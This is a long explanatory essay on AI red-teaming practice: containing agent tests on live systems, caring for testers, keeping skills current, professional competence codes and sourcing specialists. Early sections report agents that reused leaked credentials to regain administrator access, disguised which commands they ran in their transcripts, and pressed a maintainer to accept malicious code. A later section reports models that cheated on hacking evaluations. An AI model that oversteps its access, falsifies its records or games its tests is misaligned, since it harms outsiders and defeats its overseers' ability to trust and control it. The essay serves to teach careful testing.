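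Agents may leave material where other agents can find it. At AISI, one agent left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. At OpenAI, agents running on a different model found secret keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. At the end of a run, the team therefore has to delete the agent, remove the accounts, files and credentials it created or exposed, and tell the outsiders it affected. AISI worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to do this.

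A team also needs to protect its records of a test. METR found that agents had disguised which command they had run in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The trials were small, and METR saw no successful changes to the original records. Still, a team that relies only on an agent's transcript may miss something, so it should also keep network records that the agent can't reach.

### Care for the testers

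Testing can also harm the testers. In *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), Pendse and colleagues argue that red teamers' unmet mental health needs are a workplace safety problem. Unlike content moderators, who judge disturbing material that someone else made, red teamers often have to help create it. To find out whether a chatbot will encourage child abuse or suicide, a tester may spend the day writing as an abuser or a person in despair and trying to make the chatbot's replies worse.

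Pendse and colleagues look for protections in other jobs with similar demands: acting, mental health care, conflict photography and content moderation. Actors have routines for stepping out of a role after a performance, and therapists discuss difficult cases with a supervisor. They propose adapting practices like these for red teams, with employers and individual testers sharing responsibility. Sharing it is sensible because testers can't take breaks unless their schedules allow them.

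The case rests on comparison with other professions, because nobody seems to have measured how many red teamers become ill or tested which protections work best for them. Even without that research, employers can warn people about the material before they agree to see it, let them switch tasks without giving a reason, limit their hours on the worst content and pay for counselling. Short-term testers are especially easy to overlook. A nurse who joins for a week to judge answers about self-harm may have no colleague to talk to afterwards, and the effects may appear after the contract ends.

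Poor care for testers can also make the results worse. A distressed or numb tester may skim the answers that most need careful reading, and one who can't ask to stop may quietly avoid the most upsetting subjects. The report would then show few failures in those areas.

### What a team should be able to show

Before a team tests an agent that can act on live systems, it should be able to show the client at least the following:

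- **Permission.** The owner of every live system in the test has agreed to it in writing.
- **A reason for using live systems.** The team can explain why a copy or a simulation wouldn't answer the question, and has made that judgement for the current model.
- **Tested limits.** The team has listed everything the agent can reach, including through shared services, and someone has tried to get out from inside the sandbox.
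- **A workable task.** Someone has checked that the task has a permitted solution. The instructions state what is off limits and allow the agent to give up.
- **Live monitoring.** Someone who knows what the test should look like is watching it, with records that the agent can't change.
- **Authority to stop.** A named person on every shift can end the test without asking a manager or the client.
- **A plan for afterwards.** The team knows how it will store dangerous outputs, undo the agent's changes and contact anyone affected.
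- **Support for testers.** Everyone knows what they may see, how to step away and whom to talk to.

A team that can't contain the test should refuse to run it on live systems. The hospital can't judge this from documents alone, because a plan that looks complete may still fail overnight. It could ask for a rehearsal in which a harmless program inside the sandbox tries to contact a forbidden address at a time the monitoring staff don't know. This would show whether the limits held, how long the staff took to notice, and whether the person on duty stopped the run or looked for someone to ask.

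## How do practitioners keep their knowledge current?

Passing such a rehearsal shows that a team can contain the system it is testing now, but the next system may be more capable. AISI's trouble in July began partly because it applied a judgement about older models to newer ones. A red teamer's knowledge of attacks, defences, tools and rules can also become outdated, sometimes within weeks.

### What goes out of date, and how fast

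Models change fastest. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026). Earlier in the year, Google had released four of its smaller Flash models in 106 days (Shao, *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days*, 2026). At November's pace, Google would release about two new models during a test of 20 business days, the period the EU's Code gives as an example.

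The model behind a product can change while the product keeps its name. Constantin (2026), in *‘3x the speed and 60% of the cost’*, reports that Neon replaced an earlier model, Argon, in the Gemini app. An October red-team report on the app could therefore be out of date by late November.

A new version of a model can be less safe than the last, so practitioners need to test each one. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used an automated attacker to run matched attacks on three Anthropic models. Resistance improved markedly from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, but Fable 5.1, a minor update, lost most of the gain. Opus 4.8 did worst on operational and technical requests and Fable 5 on requests for information, so a tester who knew only the older model's weaknesses would have focused on the wrong kind of request. The study concludes that a result holds for one version and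 one category of harm. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, which needs its own test.

Better defences can make a tester's skills inadequate without the tester noticing. In December 2025, UK AISI reported that finding jailbreaks for biological misuse took 40 times as long on one model as on another released six months earlier. AISI still found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. If a skilled tester needed 15 minutes to jailbreak the older model, the newer one would take ten hours. A team that still set aside only an afternoon would probably find nothing and report no vulnerabilities.

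Judgements about what a model can't do go out of date too. UK AISI found in May 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete alone had been doubling every few months, and that the doubling was getting faster. If the length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. A year-old opinion that an agent could never get out of a particular sandbox is therefore very weak evidence about current agents.

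A product can also change while its model stays the same. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) points out that developers revise instructions, add tools and give the model new documents to search, any of which can weaken a defence that used to work. If the hospital connects its assistant to a new source of patient letters, someone should repeat the prompt injection tests.

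Rules change less often, but a tester can easily miss a change. The European Commission's power to fine developers, for example, is a few months old. A new European standard, ETSI EN 304 223, calls for security testing before release and before deployment, according to HackerOne's *Europe's New AI Security Standard*. HackerOne sells security testing, so a team should read the standard itself before advising a client.

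Some knowledge lasts much longer than the rest. The arithmetic of rare failures and most of what a nurse knows about drug allergies will be the same next year, so a small team can spend most of its study time on knowledge that changes faster.

### Catalogues and incident reports

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of ways to attack AI systems. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with 16 companies helped add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly and lets readers filter techniques by maturity, which helps them separate emerging threats from established ones.

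A catalogue of attack techniques such as ATLAS gives testers ideas to try and a shared vocabulary for their reports. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation* (2026), from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, matches attacks on the OpenClaw agent framework to ATLAS entries and identifies the techniques attackers relied on. Someone testing a different agent could start with those techniques. But an ATLAS entry doesn't show how often a technique works on the client's product, and ATLAS won't include techniques nobody has reported.

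AI red teamers also need to follow ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional attacks. Its October 2026 edition added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems and techniques involving AI, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

The security foundation OWASP publishes a shorter list, the ten most serious risks for applications built on language models. For the 2026 edition, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) compared practitioners' views with thousands of real incidents. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes the gap to teams working hard to stop these attacks, so that fewer successful ones reach a public database.

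That is plausible, especially since attackers in CAISI's contest succeeded against every model. But one could use the same explanation to dismiss a low count for any risk that practitioners fear. Victims may also fail to notice an attack or prefer not to report it. A team should use the list as a reminder of what to consider and rank the risks separately for each product.

Practitioners can also learn from what changed since the previous edition. "Excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs, rose from sixth place to third. A tester who studied only the 2025 list might still treat it as a secondary problem in a product that can send emails and move money.

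Full incident reports contain more detail than either catalogue, including the decisions that let a problem continue, but they can take a long time to appear. Anthropic found one of the incidents in its partner's tests about seven months after it happened, and no outsider could have learned from it before then.

### Papers, competitions and peer review

Research papers often describe an attack before it reaches a catalogue. The success rates they report go out of date quickly, and many can't be reproduced because the developer has changed the model. Their lessons about method tend to last longer and can still apply after the models they tested are no longer used. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, warns that most tests of defences use a fixed list of known attacks, whereas real attackers adapt when they fail.

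Competitions offer practice against recent systems. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes one with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, where competitors could watch an agent's reasoning and tool use as it responded. Seeing why an attempt failed helps people learn quickly, but it can also give them false confidence, because a client's product may show an attacker only the final answer. Competitions, like exams, also give little practice in deciding what is worth testing.

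Peer review can reveal habits that a team no longer notices. Auditors already use it. According to CertPro, which sells compliance services, the accountancy body AICPA encourages reviewers in new guidance to examine several engagements at firms that do many of them, and to look at how those firms use templates and automated processes.

An AI red team could ask an outside tester to read the transcripts and reports from two of its past jobs. The reviewer might notice that the team tested both clients' products with nearly the same prompts, or that it called a product safe after trying each prompt once. Clients would have to agree to share the material, and some will refuse. Because the field is so small, the reviewer may be a competitor or may have learned the same outdated methods.

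### Official guidance

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), a network of government AI institutes from nine countries and the EU, completed its first joint guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. Its members include the institutes in Britain, the United States, Japan and Kenya. The guidance covers tests that software grades automatically, mainly those that measure what a model can do.

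One of the network's most useful recommendations is to use separate questions for eliciting a model's best performance and for scoring it. Evaluators often adjust their prompts and settings until a model performs well. If they then report the score on the same questions, they may have found a method that works only on those questions. The network suggests using two to five questions for early experiments, then roughly 70–80% of the set for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. No question should appear in more than one group, and evaluators shouldn't look at the last group while they tune.

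Under the guidance, evaluators should also compare an AI grader's marks with human judgements on a representative sample. They should keep complete logs and record the model version, the company serving the model and every relevant setting. The same model can have noticeably different abilities depending on which company serves it. Its answers can vary even with randomness set to zero, for instance because of how the provider groups requests.

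A red teamer can use all of this, but the guidance explicitly leaves out red teaming. It also leaves out tests of agents, assessments that need a domain expert, and the interpretation of results. For agents, it refers readers to other documents, including one by METR. A team that followed the guidance perfectly could still fail to contain an agent or to recognise a dangerous answer about insulin.

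The network plans to pay particular attention to agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Some members have also published their own advice. The French institute suggests that evaluators with little time first identify which decision the test will inform and which results would change it, then start with light tests to see whether deeper work is worthwhile.

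### Study credits and current skill

Professionals can collect study credits for courses, talks and conferences to show that they keep learning. Credits are easy to count and may be a reasonable way to make sure everyone has heard about a new law. They are poor evidence that someone can still do the work, because a tester could attend 40 hours of talks on agents without ever having tested one.

A practical test on a current system is better evidence, although a short one is imprecise. If a tester finds 7 out of 10 planted flaws, the 95% confidence interval for her true rate on flaws of that kind is about 35% to 93%, so it makes sense to combine several tests before judging one colleague better than another. The flaws also have to be new to her, since otherwise the test measures her memory.

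A holder could have renewed a certificate by attending talks or by taking a practical test. A client should ask which, because a recent renewal date is weak evidence of current knowledge if the holder only attended talks. If there was a test, the client should also ask which systems it used and when it took place.

### Working with AI tools

Many testers now use AI in their work. In a CREST survey of 62 providers in 19 countries, published in March 2026, 76% had increased their use of AI over the past year and 69% used it in penetration testing (Jones, 2026, *How AI is Changing Penetration Testing*). Poireault (2026), in *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, describes the 69% as using AI in "daily service delivery", but CREST's own account doesn't give a frequency.

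Most of this use is fairly cautious. CREST's *AI in Penetration Testing* puts use at 47% for writing reports and 44% for scanning, but only 9% for agents that test autonomously. The survey covered CREST-accredited companies, which may be more careful than others. A larger survey by the security training organisation SANS found that 61% of practitioners used AI in red team work in 2026, up from 33% a year earlier. These surveys mainly concern conventional security, so AI red teams may use the tools differently.

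A tester who relies on such a tool must be able to check what it reports. If an AI tool reports that it got the hospital's assistant to reveal another patient's record, the tester has to find out whether the record exists, because the assistant may have invented it. If it exists, she needs to know which account the tool was using and whether that account had permission to see the record. She should then repeat the attack herself and compare the result with the hospital's access logs.

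The tool may also have taken a shortcut. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding models that cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. A tool that finds an answer left behind in the test environment can truthfully report that it has the answer without having broken into anything, so someone has to review what it did.

Checking for flaws that the tool missed is harder. The tester needs to know which parts of the product the tool reached and which attacks it tried. She can also plant a flaw and see whether the tool finds it. If it misses an obvious one, she has little reason to trust it when it reports no flaws in the rest of the product.

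Respondents to CREST's survey complained about both false confidence and the work of validation. If a tool produces 60 possible findings a day and each takes 15 minutes to check, a day's output takes one person 15 hours. A team with one checker will start to skim. It would do better to run the tool less often, or to check the most serious findings fully and state in the report that it only sampled the rest.

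Some people reasonably worry that testers who rely on AI tools will lose their own skills, since checking a result takes the same knowledge as producing it. A junior tester who has never mapped a system by hand may not notice that the tool left out half of it. Many people also discover that they don't understand a finding when they try to write it up, and drafting reports is now one of the main jobs testers give to AI.

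However, many providers told CREST that they used the time AI tools saved them to improve their work. An experienced tester who spends less time formatting reports and more time investigating odd behaviour may well become more skilled. Losing a skill also matters less if the tool is always available and does that job reliably, but testers will still need the skill when a client forbids sending its data to an outside model.

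The risk is probably greatest for beginners, who have no earlier skill to fall back on. To find out how its members are affected, a team can have each of them test a small system without AI once or twice a year and compare the results over time. Beginners should do some of every kind of task by hand before they supervise a tool that does it.

### A routine for a small team

A three-person team can't read everything, but it can keep a file of its past findings and rerun the prompts whenever a client changes models. Each entry needs the exact prompt, the settings, the model version, the answer and an explanation of why the answer was harmful. The team should try each prompt several times, along with some rewordings, and grade the old and new answers the same way, because a stricter grader could make the new model look worse.

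*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026) used a similar method on Gemma, a family of Google models. The researchers developed a set of attacks against each model and replayed it against the others. If old attacks still work on a newer model, its safety improvements may be superficial. If they fail, the team learns much less, because those attacks exploited the old model's weaknesses and the new one may have others. The team therefore also needs to develop new attacks for each new model.

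The researchers found that safety didn't rise steadily from one generation to the next, but their evidence is weak because they repeated the process only three times per model. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. Even if all three results for one model were better than all three for the other, a split that extreme in either direction would occur by chance 10% of the time (2 in 20). An earlier version of the paper gave figures of about 3%, but the researchers withdrew them because they came from a software fault. Four repetitions per model would have made 3% possible, since eight results can be divided into two groups of four in 70 ways.

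A team can check its own skills every three months by having one member plant new flaws in a copy of a current system for the others to find. The members should take turns planting the flaws so that everyone is tested, and a domain expert may have to write some of them. Rerunning old findings checks the product rather than the team's skills.

The team should record every failure it missed and why. Perhaps nobody tried the attack, or a tester provoked the failure but didn't recognise it, or an AI tool found it and a tester dismissed it. The remedy depends on the cause. For example, more practice with prompts won't help a tester who can't tell that the drug dose in a model's answer is wrong.

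Each skill should also have a date after which its holder must show it again. The team might start with these intervals:

| Skill | Show it again after | Show it sooner if |
|---|---|---|
| Finding jailbreaks and prompt injections | 3 months | The client changes models |
| Containing an agent | 3 months | The agent gets a new model or tool |
| Checking an AI tool's findings | 6 months | The team changes tools |
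| Judging medical answers | 1 year | Clinical guidance changes |
| Designing tests and counting results | 2 years | A reviewer finds a serious mistake |

The team should then use the record of misses to adjust the intervals. If people keep passing the six-month test easily, the team can wait longer, and if they often fail the one-year test, it should hold that test more often.

Retesting also gives a product's test results a date. AIUC-1, the certificate for AI agents, involves thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents, according to Schellman, which audits companies against it. LatticeFlow AI's published text of the standard calls for qualified third parties to test for harmful outputs at least every three months, so a buyer can expect a fairly recent result. But a product can change models more than once in that time, so the buyer should ask which version was tested and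 when.

The routine takes little time. Suppose the client's model changes six times a year, replaying the old findings takes one person a day each time, and all three team members each spend a day per quarter on the planted flaws. The total is 18 working days a year, less than 3% of the team's time. A member who fails a test or misses its date can still help with the kind of work it covers, but a colleague whose skill is current should check the results.

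## What do professional codes say about work beyond one's competence?

In a small team, a member whose skill has lapsed can keep working if a colleague checks the results. Professional codes address the more basic question of whether someone who lacks a skill may take the work at all. The codes for computing and security mostly require people to stay within their competence and give little guidance for a field so new that nobody is fully competent. Psychologists and lawyers have more detailed rules for that situation.

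### Codes for computing and security

Principle 2.6 of the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, an international society for computing professionals, makes professionals responsible for judging whether an assignment is within their competence (ACM, 2018). If they discover before or during the work that they lack a necessary skill, they must tell the client or employer, who can then give them time to learn it, find someone who already has it, or drop the work. The professional's own ethical judgement is the final guide, so a tester can still refuse even if the client has agreed to wait.

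BCS, The Chartered Institute for IT (formerly the British Computer Society), has a stricter rule. BCS (2022) requires members to take on only work within their professional competence, and to claim only skills they can demonstrate. The code has no exception for people who plan to learn on the job. But an appendix asks anyone leading a first-of-its-kind project to use peer review and support where appropriate, which suggests the rule doesn't bar members from all new work. An older BCS *Code of Good Practice* (2004) was looser, advising people to be cautious about work they weren't qualified for and to proceed only if their management accepted the consequences.

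ISC2, the security certification body best known for the CISSP, has a code of ethics with four mandatory canons, one of which requires diligent and competent service. Infosec Institute's *The ISC2 code of ethics* reproduces the guidance under that canon, which is to provide only services for which you are "fully competent and qualified". Read literally, this guidance would stop almost anyone from testing a new kind of AI agent.

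In February 2026 ISC2 added a longer document, the *Code of Professional Conduct*, intended for all cybersecurity professionals, certified or not. The code asks them to be open about the areas they are qualified in and to communicate any limits in their education, training and experience. Its passage on AI covers governance and security controls for new technology, but not who is competent to test it.

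The closest rules to red teaming come from the accreditation body CREST, whose *Code of Conduct* (2024) covers consultants who deliver its accredited services. They may accept only assignments for which they are qualified and competent, and they must seek advice from qualified colleagues on anything beyond their abilities. Together, these rules seem to let a tester take a job with an unfamiliar part if someone who understands that part advises on it. Consultants must also state any limitations when they give a professional opinion, and object in writing if a client's requirement is unrealistic.

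The CREST code applies only when a company is accredited for the service and its contract with the client refers to CREST. A hospital that hires a CREST member to test its AI assistant should therefore check whether the contract does so. The code's list of services includes penetration testing and incident response but not AI red teaming, although the list is open-ended. If a CREST company delivers a service it isn't accredited for, it has to make that clear in its report.

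### What happens to someone who breaks the rules

These codes have limited force because an AI red teamer can usually work without belonging to any of the four bodies. A nurse or linguist who joins a red team for a week is unlikely to belong to one. A member who breaks a code risks losing a membership or certificate, which may matter a lot to an employer but doesn't stop the person from testing AI systems.

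As of 2022, ACM's enforcement procedures apply to its members, with penalties ranging from a letter of admonishment to expulsion. A complaint must normally arrive within 180 days, and three-quarters of ACM's council must vote for a penalty after a full hearing. Don Gotterbarn, who led the work on the 2018 code, described a gentler approach in Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018): "We'll talk to you about it." ACM mainly hoped that the code would influence the industry's culture.

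BCS can expel a member, and it obliges members to report any breach they learn of. ISC2 also expects members to report each other, and a panel of peers can recommend action that leads to the loss of a certificate. But the ISC2 penalty is for members who break the code "intentionally or knowingly". A tester who sincerely but wrongly believes she can judge medical answers hasn't knowingly broken the code.

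CREST can revoke a person's qualifications, ban them from its exams and inform third parties. Under CREST's *Complaints Handling Process (Individuals)* (2025), clients should first try to settle a complaint with the consultant, and CREST expects to deal with most complaints within eight weeks. It can ask independent experts to review its recommendations, but all sides must agree on the experts. Such a review could help in an AI case, where CREST's own staff may not know whether a test was done well.

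All these procedures depend on someone noticing poor work. The six-month limit on ACM complaints could easily pass before a hospital learns that its red team missed a flaw. Exam cheating is easier to define than poor work, and NCC Group (2021), a security company, has acknowledged a CREST investigation into conduct around exams. Some of the company's staff allegedly broke the code between about 2012 and 2014. None of the four bodies seems to have published a case against someone for taking on AI red teaming without the necessary skills.

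### Engineers, psychologists and lawyers

Engineers have one of the strictest rules, but it lets them share work. Section II.2 of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) code requires engineers to accept assignments only when education or experience has qualified them in the technical field. They must not sign documents on subjects in which they lack competence. However, an engineer can coordinate and sign for an entire project if the qualified engineers who prepared each technical part have signed that part.

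The engineers' approach is more demanding than CREST's duty to seek advice. A security tester who asks a nurse a few questions and then writes the clinical findings herself has sought advice, but nobody with clinical competence has taken responsibility for the result. Under the engineers' approach, the nurse would write and sign the clinical section.

The NSPE's ethics board has applied the rule to software that seems to supply the missing knowledge. In one case, an engineer ordered a CD-ROM for designing facilities and used it to offer services outside his training. The board objected that he was in effect "self-certifying" his competence. It accepted that engineers should use new technology, but not as a substitute for engineering judgement. A red teamer who can't judge drug doses and asks a chatbot to judge them is in much the same position.

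A lack of money for training doesn't create an exception to the rule on signatures either. The Online Ethics Center describes an engineer whom an Army official asked to certify arms storage rooms and racks. He had no significant training in the relevant regulations, and although courses existed, there was no money to send him on one. He could report what he had seen without certifying that the rooms met the regulations.

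Psychologists have more room to learn under Standard 2.01 of the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017). The standard starts with the familiar duty to work within one's competence, then addresses three harder situations. Georgia's state regulations for psychologists, as published by Justia, repeat these provisions.

- A psychologist planning to work with a new population, technique or technology must first get relevant training, supervised experience, consultation or study.
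- If people would otherwise go without a mental health service, a psychologist with closely related training may provide it while making a reasonable effort to become competent.
- In an emerging area with no recognised standards for training, psychologists may work if they take reasonable steps to ensure that their work is competent and to protect people from harm.

The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.1, a template that US states adapt for their own rules, requires lawyers to have the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that a case reasonably needs. The official comments allow a lawyer to take a case in a wholly unfamiliar field if the lawyer can become competent through study or works with a lawyer who is already competent in that field. In an emergency, a lawyer without the usual skill may help if it is impractical to consult another lawyer or refer the client to one,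 but should do only what is reasonably necessary at the time.

A red team could use a similar emergency rule. If an agent starts sending strange traffic at night, a tester who doesn't understand the behaviour can still stop the run and save the records, but shouldn't decide alone that it is safe to restart.

### Decline the work, learn in time, or share it

Across the codes, a professional who lacks a skill has three options: decline the work, accept it and become competent in time, or do it with someone who is already competent. All the codes allow declining, but they differ on the other two.

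| Code | May someone accept the work and learn in time? | May someone accept it and work with a competent person? |
|---|---|---|
| ACM | Yes, if the client knows and agrees to wait | No specific rule, but the client can choose someone else |
| BCS | No exception in the main rule | Asks for peer review on first-of-its-kind projects |
| ISC2 | No exception in the guidance | No specific rule |
| CREST | No exception in the rule on accepting work | Yes, for parts on which a qualified colleague advises |
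| NSPE | No, the engineer must already be qualified | Yes, if qualified engineers sign their own parts |
| American Psychological Association | Yes, with suitable preparation | Consultation and supervision are ways to prepare |
| American Bar Association | Yes, if reasonable preparation is enough | Yes |

Other professional bodies have rules that fall between the strictest and the most flexible of these. ISACA's *Code of Professional Ethics*, for people who audit and manage information systems, limits members to work they can "reasonably expect to complete" with the necessary skills, which seems to allow a tester to learn a skill before it is needed. RICS, the surveyors' body, lets members enter a new area without direct experience if they have the knowledge, skills and resources. Management accountants can respond to a gap in their competence with research, expert help or advice from a superior,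 according to FM's *Ethics in action*.

Learning a skill in time for the work is most practical when the gap is small and testers can check whether they have learned it. A security engineer who has tested chatbots but not agents might spend two weeks practising on a copy of an agent with planted flaws. The engineer can't become a pharmacist in two weeks, but working with one would solve that problem, provided the pharmacist sees the answers that matter and has a say in the report.

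Professionals can also share too much of their work. The NSPE ethics board considered an engineer who lacked the skills for a structural design. If he passed the design to another firm, the board would wonder what the client had hired him to do. A client might fairly ask the same of a red team that subcontracted all the testing and wrote only the summary.

### Do the rules for new fields suit AI red teaming?

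A strict competence rule could leave new AI systems untested. If only people with experience of a new kind of agent may test it, nobody can gain that experience, and the developer may release it anyway. The BCS provision for first-of-its-kind projects avoids the worst of this problem, because a tester can be competent in the relevant skills without having tested that product before.

Because AI red teaming has no settled standard of training, a tester could proceed under the psychologists' provision for emerging areas after taking reasonable steps to become competent and protect those affected. It is difficult to decide which steps are reasonable. The American Psychological Association's draft revision of the code (2024) defines "reasonable" by the prevailing judgement of psychologists doing similar work in similar circumstances. The draft drew more than 2,650 comments (Society of Addiction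 Psychology, 2025), so the final wording may change.

That definition works much better in a profession with many experienced members than in AI red teaming, where many people are new. If most testers share a bad habit, such as trying each prompt only once, any of them could call it reasonable. A red team therefore needs a standard that doesn't depend only on what other red teams do, such as the number of attempts needed to detect a failure that occurs 1% of the time.

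Much of AI red teaming relies on established expertise. Statisticians know how to estimate rare failures, pharmacists know which doses are dangerous, and security engineers know how to check whether a sandbox has an open internet connection. A team can't excuse a mistake in any of these by pointing out that AI is new. The exception for emerging areas fits better where even specialists disagree, such as over how to tell whether a group of agents has begun to cooperate in secret.

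The rule for unavailable services fits red teaming less well. It assumes that someone in distress is usually better off seeing a psychologist with related training than seeing nobody. But a weak red-team test can leave people worse off than no test, because the client may relax other precautions after a clean report.

In the earlier invented example, 30 of 100 products have a serious flaw, and a weak team finds only six of the flaws. Suppose that nurses check each product's output, and that these checks prevent harm from half of the flawed products. If nobody tests the products, 15 cause harm. If the weak team tests them and the developers repair the six flaws, 12 cause harm, provided the nurses keep checking. But if hospitals stop the checks because of the clean reports, all 24 remaining flawed products cause harm. The weak test is worth having only if the client doesn't rely on it too much.

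A system that goes untested doesn't have to be released. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, principle 2.5 of the ACM code calls for reassessing it frequently as it develops, or for not deploying it. Testers rarely decide whether to deploy a system, but they can tell the client that no qualified person has tested it, and the client can delay the release.

### When the people at risk never agreed

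A therapy patient can ask about a psychologist's training and go elsewhere. The hospital's patients probably don't know that a red team exists, and they can't refuse the risk that it will miss a dangerous answer. A test on the live system may also harm them directly. In AISI's July incident, an agent pressed a maintainer to accept malicious code, though the maintainer had never agreed to take part in a test.

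Under the ACM rule, a hospital can agree to let a tester learn on the job, and under the old BCS guidance its managers could have accepted the consequences. The managers can reasonably accept the risk of wasting the fee, but they have much less right to accept for patients the risk that nobody on the team will notice a missing drug allergy.

The codes do cover outsiders. The BCS duty to respect the rights of third parties extends to anyone a member's work might affect, even if they are unaware of it. The psychologists' rule on emerging areas, which Elite Learning's *Pennsylvania Psychology 15-Hour Ebook Continuing Education* reproduces in full, lists clients, patients, students, research participants and "others". Neither provision requires a professional to get permission from everyone who might be affected.

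Getting permission from the people at risk would often be impossible, and other professions don't manage it either. People who drive across a bridge haven't approved the engineer, but rely on rules that keep unqualified people from signing the design. This may be one reason engineers have less freedom than psychologists to learn as they go. AI red teaming is closer to engineering than to therapy in that the people at risk usually have no contact with the professional and can't judge the work.

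So the reply from the emerging-field rule holds only in some cases. A tester who is still learning can reasonably explore a copy of the hospital's assistant that contains invented records, as long as the hospital knows what the tester can't judge. The worst likely result is a poor report that the hospital knows to treat with caution. The same tester shouldn't work alone on the live system, or write the report that determines whether patients will use it. For that work, "reasonable steps" would have to include finding someone who already has the skill.

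### Can people judge their own competence?

Most of these rules rely on professionals to recognise their own limits. The ACM duty to disclose a gap in competence applies only once the professional has identified one. Clients are often no better able to spot such gaps. The IFoA's guidance on *The Actuaries' Code* says that users of such specialist work can find it hard to know whether an actuary is competent, so actuaries must make sure that they are.

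An older version of the BCS code suggested three questions for self-assessment. Do I know this technology or something similar? Have I completed similar work successfully? Can I show that I know enough about the business to do this job? The questions are sensible, but the second is risky for a red teamer, because a weak tester may count every report that found no problems as a success.

The best-known research on the subject is *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999). Kruger and Dunning tested students on humour, grammar and logic and asked them how they had done compared with others. Those in the bottom quarter scored, on average, at the 12th percentile but put themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that these students lacked the skills they needed to recognise their mistakes. This became known as the Dunning-Kruger effect.

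Critics point out that much of the pattern could appear even if weak performers were no worse than anyone else at judging themselves. If everyone guessed that they were at the 60th percentile, regardless of ability, the bottom quarter, whose true average is about the 12th or 13th, would overestimate themselves by more than 47 points. The top quarter, at about the 87th or 88th, would underestimate themselves by more than 27. A graph of these guesses would look a lot like the famous result. Luck in the test adds to the effect, because some people score in the bottom quarter on a bad day and their higher opinion of themselves is partly right.

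Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) tried to avoid these problems in *The Dunning-Kruger effect is (mostly) a statistical artefact* by using methods that the artefact doesn't distort. They compared 929 people's estimates of their own intelligence with their test scores and found no sign that low scorers judged themselves less accurately. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021) tested thousands of people on grammar and logic, and did find evidence that low performers were worse at telling whether their answers were right. The artefact therefore probably explains much of the original graph, but weak performers may also be worse at judging their own performance.

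A more important problem for red teams is that people often misjudge their own competence. Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues (2006) reviewed studies that compared doctors' self-assessments with outside measures. In 13 of 20 comparisons, the two had little, no or an inverse relationship. Doctors have long training and frequent contact with colleagues. AI red teamers often have neither, though nobody seems to have compared their self-assessments with outside measures.

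Outside review helps whether or not the Dunning-Kruger effect is real. Suppose 100 testers consider a job for which 40 are competent, and competent and incompetent testers alike judge themselves correctly 70% of the time. Then 28 competent testers and 18 others will accept, so 39% of those who accept aren't competent. A reviewer who correctly judges 80% of testers, and whose mistakes are unrelated to theirs, would pass about 22 of the competent testers and four of the others, reducing that share to about 14%.

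If the weaker testers judge their own competence correctly only 40% of the time, 36 of them will accept the work, and 56% of all who accept won't be competent. The same reviewer reduces that share to about 24%. In both cases, review removes most of the unsuitable testers but also turns away about six of the 28 competent ones.

The calculation would look worse if the reviewer shared the testers' blind spots. For example, a second security engineer may be as impressed by a fluent medical answer as the first. The review should also look at work samples, since a reviewer who only asks testers how confident they are will learn little beyond what the testers already believe.

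Colleagues can often provide this review before a client has to. In the structural design case, the NSPE board held that an engineer who found that a colleague on the project lacked the training had a duty to confront him and recommend that he withdraw. This is a lot to ask of a junior tester whose manager has already promised the client a report, so the team should decide in advance whom the tester can go to with such a concern.

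## How can a red team bring in the skills it lacks?

A red team that admits it lacks a skill can often still take the job, because several professional codes let people share work with a competent colleague. The codes leave most details open, so the team has to decide what the specialist will see and who makes the final decision on a disputed answer. It also has to choose a specialist in a subject that nobody on the team understands.

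### Five arrangements and the jobs they suit

Hiring makes sense for a skill the team needs on most jobs. Developers told GAO, the US Congress's audit office, that their evaluation teams may include subject experts and lawyers as well as the people who build the models. If a pharmacist costs $150,000 a year as an employee and $1,500 a day as a contractor, hiring her is cheaper only if the team has more than 100 days of work for her a year. She may also lose touch with current practice if she stops seeing patients, so a part-time post might suit both her and the team better.

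Subcontracting works for a self-contained part of the job, such as checking how a client has set up its cloud accounts. It works badly when a flaw involves several parts of a system. If one firm tests a hospital's database and another tests its chatbot, both may miss an attack that uses the chatbot to reach the database.

When the hard part is deciding what counts as harm, the specialist should lead. For a companion chatbot that distressed teenagers use, a child psychiatrist could choose the situations to test and write the grading rules. The AI testers would then work out how to create those situations and how many attempts to make.

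A standing network is a group of specialists whom the team has already vetted and signed up. It suits needs that are hard to predict, like a sudden job in Tagalog. Its members may be busy when the job arrives. They also may not have used a language model for a year, so the team has to give them some paid practice between jobs.

Sometimes only a government has the knowledge a red team lacks. Much of what experts know about nuclear weapons, for example, is secret, and a private red team can't hire someone to reveal it. The team can work with a government agency instead, but it can't fully check the agency's reasoning, and it may lose the agency's help when political priorities change.

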